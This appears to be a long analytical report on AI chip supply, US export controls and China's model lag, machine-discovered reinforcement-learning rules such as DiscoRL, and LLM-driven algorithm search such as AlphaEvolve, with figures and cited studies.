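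The main obstacle is the fab's dependence on other layers. TSMC needs ASML's machines and other firms' memory, and any of those suppliers could demand a share of the profits or stop deliveries. Its customers would sue if it used their designs, and they would move orders to Samsung or Intel where they could. The governments of Taiwan and the United States would be very unlikely to let one manufacturer take over the supply of AI labour. TSMC would also be giving up assured sales for a business in which it has few if any data centres, customers or research staff. Chip makers are more likely to take their share by raising prices, as Nvidia's profits suggest is already happening.

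Custom chips limit Nvidia's control of AI chips. Google's lead in computing capacity comes from its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents and about a fifth of the world total. Nvidia therefore cannot supply 86 percent of the world's AI computing power. Akimitsu's 86 percent may instead be a share of sales revenue, in which TPUs would count for less because Google pays close to manufacturing cost for them.

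Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, and by the end of 2025 one campus in Indiana gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in Trainium chips. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, though Epoch AI says they make far fewer than Google and Amazon, and Nvidia still supplied most of the computing power of every hyperscaler except Google. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply could turn to TPUs or Trainium. But custom chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they reduce Nvidia's control over the chip supply but not that of TSMC or the memory makers.

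### What the United States has kept from China

American export controls come closest to a real test of the control route. In October 2022, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with chips designed to stay within the limits, including the H800 and later the H20. When Washington tightened the rules on the H20 in 2025, official Nvidia exports to China paused. Huawei then became China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

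In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips carried a 25 percent tariff.

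China's government then blocked most of the deliveries because it wants the country's technology companies to buy domestic processors. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, with better memory. Chinese companies owned five percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about a million, so the chips in Hong Kong would have increased their stock by about 60 percent.

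In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. The US government still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, and the H200 is two generations behind Rubin.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's 5 percent figure does not count. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44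 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That loss would be about five or six times the yearly rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China. This is one bank's forecast, reported third-hand, and Nvidia expects other customers to take the chips, but it suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely much more on renting chips than on buying them.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models lag

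If control of chips gives a lead, Chinese models should trail American ones. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the lag of open-weight models is partial evidence on whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one. Epoch AI tracks the open-weight lag in its Capabilities Index and lists other results on its *Open-weight models* page.

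| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general capability | about 8 months |
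| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in this field. UK AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it has fewer of them. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

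The four-month figure for general capability probably understates the open models' lag. Over the same period they trailed by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is closer to seven months of progress, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones.

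A small difference in test scores can hide a long delay, because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for all the leading models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026) reported as near parity, but that percentage can't be converted into a number of months.

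How far China seems to lag behind the United States in AI depends heavily on the test. In May 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks after he spoke. But most of those benchmarks did not test cyber capabilities. On cyber tasks, the two government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. K3's results therefore did little to refute Amodei's estimate, but they did show that the gap in everyday work had become small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching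 Up?* (2026), judge that K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. That second lag can't be measured today and depends on how many chips the follower can get.

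### DeepSeek and the explanations for a short lag

DeepSeek became the standard example of a company that does without the best chips. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Epoch AI's data also provide a somewhat firmer comparison. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 on the Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 three months earlier, with about eight times the training compute.

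Chinese developers then kept improving their models with little extra training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025 with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10^24. From R1's May version to Kimi K2.5, the score rose by 6 points in eight months, while training compute rose by less than 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025 with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures are estimates and may omit some post-training, but these limitations would not easily explain a tenfold difference.

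Better methods could explain these results. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs much less memory and a reinforcement learning procedure that needs less compute. A developer that is short of chips also has a strong reason to use them efficiently. But in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that such developers innovate faster overall. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. DeepSeek could build R1 within months partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. Such copying shortens a lag but cannot put the follower ahead, and American developers can also copy DeepSeek's published methods.

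Distillation could account for part of the gap too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The benefit varies by test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the small model scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3, but 49.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5. A company that relies heavily on distillation can therefore look closer to the frontier on some benchmarks than it is in general.

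Observers disagree about how much distillation helped Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thinks it contributed little and credits Moonshot's careful work on data, algorithms and training environments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model does so much worse on cyber tasks. The uneven results fit that explanation, but they could also arise if Moonshot focused more on everyday coding than on cyber skills.

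Smuggled chips may also have helped. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that over 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite the controls, and later reports describe shipments worth several billion dollars. Epoch AI considers the smuggled supply far too small to close a gap of millions of chips, but it is more than enough for a single training run. Ten thousand H100s, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would finish a run of R1's size in 12 days. We therefore can't tell from R1 whether the controls worked, because even a strict embargo with a few leaks would leave enough chips to train a similar model.

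The shortage should matter more for experiments, for serving customers and for much larger runs. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. With equally good software, developers with a tenth of the training compute would lag by about eight months, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. This match is some evidence that chips decide the size of the lead, but it may be partly luck, since Chinese developers could have weaker methods of their own and make up the difference through distillation.

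The export controls do not explain all of China's lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month after the controls began, and Chinese commentators were already asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China. Nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have caught up if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips.

Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while China's chip production is still behind. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening. American developers could widen it further by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave competitors with only older models to distil.

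## Can machines discover better ways to learn?

DeepSeek's researchers invented methods that saved compute, and machines might find such methods too. Most attempts so far have been in reinforcement learning, where researchers call the learning system an agent.

### Learning from experience and finding the rule

A system can learn from its own experience without discovering its own learning rule. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, which gives better moves than its neural network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to prefer the moves the search favoured and to predict who won. DeepMind's researchers wrote that procedure, and it did not change during training.

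A meta-learning system changes the learning procedure in two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents learn tasks under the current learning rule. In the outer loop, the system measures how well they learned and adjusts the rule. The agents can still use human data, since a machine can also search for a better way to learn from human text or photographs. AlphaZero's success without human data is therefore no evidence that machines can find better learning rules.

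Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the usual argument for both ideas in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but as computation became cheaper, search and learning overtook the hand-built knowledge because they could use more computation. The Google DeepMind team that built a system called DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to learning algorithms. People still design these by trial and error, so the team sees learning them from experience as the natural next step. The data-filtering experiments by Mohri's team also fit Sutton's pattern, since hand-made filters helped small models but held back larger ones.

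Sutton's argument rests on a few well-known successes, and it doesn't predict when a learned method will overtake a hand-designed one, which can stay ahead for years on a fixed budget. People also designed much of the methods that won, including AlphaZero's search, the Transformer, and the rules used to train them. Sutton's examples all had a clear score, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. Nobody knows how to write a reliable reward for most real-world work, and meta-learning doesn't remove this problem, because its outer loop needs a score too.

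### Discovered optimisers

Some of the largest early projects concentrated on one part of the learning rule, the optimiser. In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google replaced it with a neural network, VeLO, which takes in gradients (the directions that reduce the error) and outputs parameter changes. They trained it on many small learning problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing. In their tests, VeLO needed no tuning by hand and often trained models faster than tuned standard optimisers. Fady Rezk and colleagues retested it in 2023 and found that it did need tuning and was not reliably better or faster than its competitors.

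Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also at Google, searched through short programs instead. Their search made random changes to an optimiser's code and kept the versions that trained small models best. It needed to evaluate 30,000 candidates in a single run, even though it started from optimisers that people had designed, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

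The search produced Lion, which Chen's team published in 2023. Lion uses only the direction of a running average of past gradients, not its size, so it needs less memory than Adam, the standard optimiser. The team reported that Lion cut pre-training compute to as little as a fifth on one large image dataset, and that Google used it in a production system for search advertising. The gain was smaller in language modelling, where Lion did about as well as Adam or slightly better.

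An optimiser does not determine what an agent should predict or what counts as an error. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) tried to discover the entire learning rule, including what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. Their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) is an LSTM with about 200,000 parameters. It processes a short stretch of play backwards, so later rewards can affect what the agent learns about earlier actions. They trained LPG on simple tasks such as grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a small board, and then used the finished rule to train agents on Atari video games.

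### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Oh and several of the same colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, applies this idea on a much larger scale. It replaces learning rules designed by people, such as the one in DQN, a standard method that DeepMind developed for Atari games. A DQN agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring. DQN's learning rule moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. DQN's designers chose to have the agent predict future reward, and they chose how to calculate the target.

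DiscoRL leaves much of this open. Discovery repeats four steps:

1. A large population of agents plays many different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent puts out two sets of numbers with no preset meaning. One set depends on what the agent observes, and the other also depends on the action it might take.
2. A neural network that all the agents share, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of each agent's play, including its outputs, its rewards and the ends of games. It then sets a target for the agent's choice of actions and for each set of numbers.
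3. Each agent changes its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform, calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change.

At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are useless, but they improve as the steps repeat. The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

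In simplified form, an agent's loss in the third step is

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters, π for its probabilities of choosing each action, and y and z for the two sets of numbers without preset meaning. The hats mark the meta-network's targets, and D measures how far an output is from its target. L_aux covers two outputs with meanings set by people, namely an estimate of each action's value and a prediction about the agent's own policy.

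The fourth step uses a meta-gradient:

∇_η J ≈ E[ ∇_η θ · ∇_θ J ]

J is the reward the agents earn, and η is the meta-network's weights. The term ∇_η θ measures how the agent's parameters would change if the rule were slightly different, and ∇_θ J measures how the reward changes with those parameters. E is the average over many agents and games.

For example, suppose an agent has one parameter θ and its reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The learning rule has one adjustable number, η, and moves θ by η times the slope of the reward. At θ = 0 the slope is 6, so with η = 0.1 one update moves θ to 0.6, where the slope is 4.8. The meta-gradient is the product of the two slopes, 6 × 4.8 = 28.8. It is positive, so a slightly larger η would have earned more reward. With η = 0.5 the update moves θ to 3, where the slope is zero, so the meta-gradient is also zero.

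DiscoRL makes the same calculation for every weight in the meta-network, across a series of updates. Tracing rewards back through many updates takes a lot of memory and can make the calculation unstable, so the system traces them through only a limited number of them. Goldie's team warns that this limit biases the meta-gradient, which can leave out benefits that appear only much later in an agent's training.

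### Disco57 and Disco103

The team discovered its first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with it scored 13.86, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper. On this scale 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester, and the average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results to limit the effect of extreme games. Disco57 scored higher than any published rule designed by people and took less time to run than MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. But the team had discovered the rule on these same games, so the score is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

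Results on other games are better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition, even though it had none of the hand-written subtasks that entrants can use to guide an agent.

The team trained Disco103 on the Atari games, the 16 ProcGen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks from DMLab. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark the team reported. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are the fair tests, because Disco103 had trained on the other benchmarks.

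More computation may also have contributed to the improvement, alongside more varied games. Disco57 used 128 agents on 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours, almost twice as many core-hours. Oh and colleagues report that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the games and with the total amount of experience.

A TPU v3 chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s, so the Disco103 run took at most 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/18,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. At peak speed, one Ironwood pod could perform as many operations in 21 minutes. This estimate leaves out the experiments that led to the final run, but it still shows how quickly better and more numerous chips can make such a search feasible for more laboratories.

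Some of the predictions the agents learned to make were new. They often rose sharply before large rewards, and they contained information about how varied the agent's later actions would be. The meta-network also used predictions about later moments to set targets for earlier ones. DQN does this too, so the search rediscovered a basic idea of reinforcement learning that nobody had built into the meta-network.

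People still designed the agent's architecture, the list of outputs, the measure of distance and the outer loop. The search could only find rules that fit this design, and it moved towards them in small steps. To find a very different way of learning, people would probably have had to broaden that design first.

### How well discovered rules transfer

If more varied games produce better rules, the supply of human-made games could become a bottleneck. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether random neural networks could generate games instead. In each environment, a random network calculates what happens after each of four possible actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches a hidden random strategy's choice, and half on a random scoring of the resulting state. Gaspard chose 16 environments from 48 in which a conventional learner had beaten simple fixed patterns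 of actions. He then ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on them with smaller agents and far less experience (225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57).

He compared the finished rule with its untrained starting point on 26 games: the 16 from training, four more random environments, and six human-made games. GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all 26, but DQN beat GREMLIN on 25 of them. The table gives average scores on the six human-made games after 4 million steps (higher is better).

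| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's results were less reliable than its averages suggest. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, near DQN's average, but the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule. GREMLIN also learned more slowly than DQN. On four of the training environments, it needed 4 million steps to close 98 percent of the gap between random play and DQN's final score, while DQN had closed 99 percent after 500,000.

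Gaspard made only one discovery run, on a small budget, and the training environments had been screened using an algorithm closely related to DQN, which may have favoured DQN. His experiment shows that training a rule in random environments can improve it in ways that carry over to human-made games, but not whether more training would make the rule competitive.

More surprisingly, Disco103 itself beat DQN on only two of the six games in this test. It barely beat the untrained rule in Breakout, one of the Atari games Google had used to discover it. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and they had much less time to learn than the agents in the *Nature* paper. The poor scores therefore don't contradict the published ones, but they do suggest that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered.

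A preprint by Luo (2026), *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, supports the same conclusion. In Catch, a simple game of moving a paddle under a falling ball, Luo reversed the controls after agents had learned to play. When Disco103 and DQN could store equal amounts of old experience, Disco103's average score after the switch was 0.090 lower than DQN's. It had been 0.516 higher when the two methods stored different amounts. On two tasks without separate episodes, Disco103 scored higher on one (0.939 to 0.769) and DQN on the other (0.964 to 0.731).

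Disco103 has strengths its designers didn't aim for. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used it to train agents that have to cooperate, although Google had discovered it on agents playing alone. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed method, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, and blocked or collided with them less than half as often as MAPPO's agents did. In a navigation task, Disco103 overtook MAPPO only after training ran eight times as long.

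Luo and Li also found that team scores can be misleading. In the short navigation runs, the score of Disco103's teams rose by 1.07 points. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 points lower than before training. The improvement had come from the partner and from habits the two had formed together. Both preprints use small environments, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting performance on hard tasks.

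### Neural networks, formulas and language models as rule-finders

Goldie and Wang's 2025 study compared several search methods other than meta-gradients on five learned components of reinforcement learning. One used evolution to adjust a neural network that acted as the learning rule. The researchers also tried distilling such networks into other networks or into short formulas. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose new rules as code and gave it the results of its earlier attempts.

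The language model needed few trials, and its rules often transferred best to new tasks. When it modified part of PPO, a widely used hand-designed method, its versions did worse than the neural networks on the tasks used for discovery but better on new ones. These versions stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks. In another case, the language model's best proposal was nearly identical to Adam, a widely used optimizer.

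The same approach failed badly on an optimiser with many unusual inputs. The model could not make good use of the extra information, and many of its proposals produced errors. The approach also needed a good existing rule to start from, so the researchers could not apply it to LPG. Neural networks were the only option that handled many inputs and long training, but they took a lot of compute to train and were almost impossible to interpret. Goldie and colleagues could learn each rule only once, so some of the differences may be luck. Still, their results suggest that a search tends to find rules that transfer when it stays near known methods, and that a freer search can find something new that works only where it was found.

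Measuring transfer properly requires tests that the search has never seen. Existing collections of tasks for agents that invent algorithms contain between 7 and 75 problems, and generally score an algorithm on the same problems on which the agent developed it. DiscoGen, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, generates new tasks and hides the test datasets until the agent has finished. (It has no connection with DiscoRL despite the name.) In each field of machine learning it can produce

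N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

tasks. The agent can start from an empty file or a standard method, which gives the 2, and can aim for performance, energy savings or speed, which gives the 3. The number of set-ups is b, the number of parts of the algorithm that the agent may have to invent is m, and the number of datasets is d. Each dataset can serve for development, serve as a hidden test or stay unused, and the last bracket removes the combinations that lack a development set or a test. With two set-ups, six parts and four datasets, the formula gives 37,800 tasks. The whole system offers about 100 billion.

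Discovered algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones used for development. The team also tuned the instructions given to language-model agents that write and test algorithms, and found that tuning on a wider range of tasks gave better results, even in fields left out of the tuning. Disco103, which was trained on more varied games than Disco57, likewise did better. Variety seems to help in both cases, although neither experiment shows how far the benefit extends.

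### No known gain for frontier language models

None of these experiments trained a large language model. Reinforcement learning for language models uses methods such as PPO and DeepSeek's GRPO, as Luo notes, and people designed both. No company has published evidence that a machine-discovered learning rule has reduced the compute a frontier language model needs, though a company could be using one in secret.

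The existing results are also hard to convert into a gain in software efficiency. Agents trained with Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, which shows that they played well, but not how many FLOP the rule would save in reaching a given level of capability. Without that number, nobody can compare discovered rules with the yearly progress that human researchers make.

A search like DiscoRL's would use little compute by a frontier developer's standards. Saving 1 percent of a training run the size of Grok 4's would free 5 × 10^24 FLOP, over 180 times what the Disco103 run used. The difficulty is that the saving would have to come from a rule learned on games. A game offers at most a few dozen actions at each step and an automatic score, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, often with no automatic way to judge the result.

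Running the search on language models themselves would take far more compute. If each of 206 agents were a model that took as much compute to train as DeepSeek's R1, training all of them once would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's training run. The search would also have to compute gradients through that training. Developers would therefore have to search with much smaller models and hope that the resulting rule still worked at full scale. Small tests can mislead them about any method, and a rule stored in a neural network's weights is harder to check than one that people wrote.

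### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and co-wrote the papers on LPG and DiscoRL. He left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* puts the company's valuation at $5.1 billion and lists Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors.

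Silver's central claim is that language models are limited because they are built on human knowledge. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his goal of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". He has compared the breakthrough he hopes for with Darwin's. He and Sutton had set out the reasoning behind this goal in a 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". They expect agents to learn continuously over months or years from the results of their own actions, helped by world models, which are internal simulations that predict those results. They expect this experience to eventually far outweigh the human data that trains today's systems.

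AlphaZero is the best evidence for his view, since it surpassed human players without learning from them. But chess and Go have exact rules and clear outcomes, and a computer can play millions of games. An agent learning to run a business or cure a disease would get slow, expensive and ambiguous feedback. Language models also already learn partly from experience, through reinforcement learning. Because they train on text first, they can earn some reward from the start, while a system without that training might fail for a very long time before succeeding at anything. Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind still expect much more progress from language models.

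Ineffable is betting on learning from experience, which would not require a machine-discovered rule, but its recent hiring suggests that it may pursue one anyway. Jeremy Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, the first author of both the LPG and DiscoRL papers. The company will also need a lot of computing power. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable does not appear to have published any research results so far, so the public evidence for its approach is still its founders' work at DeepMind.

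## How much of the search for better methods can AI agents do?

The random search that found the optimiser Lion had to test thousands of programs. A language model can make better guesses because it has learned from a great deal of code and research. Several groups have therefore built systems in which a language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions become starting points for the next round.

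### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it in detail. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as sources of ideas.
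2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program and scores it. Weak versions can fail a small, cheap test and never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used a fast Gemini model to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. It can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also works better with stronger language models, so it should improve as they do.

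People still have to decide what counts as a good result. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months refining the goals and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because a program cannot score them.

### What AlphaEvolve has saved Google

One of the savings comes from Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if much of its processor capacity is still free. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to rank the available machines, using a simulator built from records of past workloads, and found a short formula:

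score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20 percent of both, and −4.75 if it would take 10 percent of the processor capacity and 40 percent of the memory. The formula therefore favours machines with plenty of room on which the job would take similar shares of both resources.

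The formula did well on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google deployed it across its fleet. When Google DeepMind publicly announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of a set of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. With this rule, an important piece of matrix-multiplication code ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had written. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, so the code must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time before.

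A saving of 1 percent is valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, but it is small compared with ordinary progress. If software improves 3x a year, the compute requirement falls by 1 percent about every three days. The new rule also makes better use of the chips without reducing the number of FLOP, and gains of that kind have a limit. The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say this kind of tuning used to take engineers several months and now takes days of automated experiments.

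AlphaEvolve achieved a 32 percent speedup in one version of FlashAttention that a large Transformer used for inference on GPUs. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. The Gemini saving came from dividing up the same arithmetic differently, not from this discovery.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of TPUs. It found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. These claims come from the company selling AlphaEvolve, which Google Cloud made generally available in July 2026, and Klarna's speedup may be due as much to inefficient original code as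 to AlphaEvolve. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

Other developers have built open-source systems on the same principle as AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The loop is therefore easy to copy, though few organisations have Google's simulators, chips and production code to use it on.

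### Auto-Research Arena

Savings that companies choose to announce don't show how often such searches fail. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on the training of small language models. The starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a 50-million-parameter model for 10 minutes on one GPU. The goal of each search was to minimise one of nine quantities, such as training time or the amount of data used, while keeping the others within limits.

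The model also had to stay good enough at predicting text. Chen and colleagues measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so a lower score is better. A program qualified if its model scored below 1.05, which is slightly above the original program's score. Each search could run 100 experiments. The team compared six ways of organising the agents' work, each with Claude Opus 5 and with GPT-6 Astra. It also ran TPE, a conventional method that only adjusts a fixed list of settings.

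The table gives the best result from any of the six for five of the nine targets.

| Target | Original program | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 210 | 240 | 510 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 399 | 152 | 160 | 388 |
| Updates to the parameters | 761 | 267 | 302 | 753 |
| FLOP per training token (millions) | 239 | 52 | 67 | 100 |
| Model parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 26.4 |

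The agents cut training time to about a third, far more than TPE did. Their gains on different targets can't be multiplied together, because each comes from a separate search that could use more of one resource to save another. Some of the gain comes from the looser quality limit. In shorter searches for the smallest model, one method got down to 18.9 million parameters with the limit at 1.05, but only to 26.5 million at 1.02.

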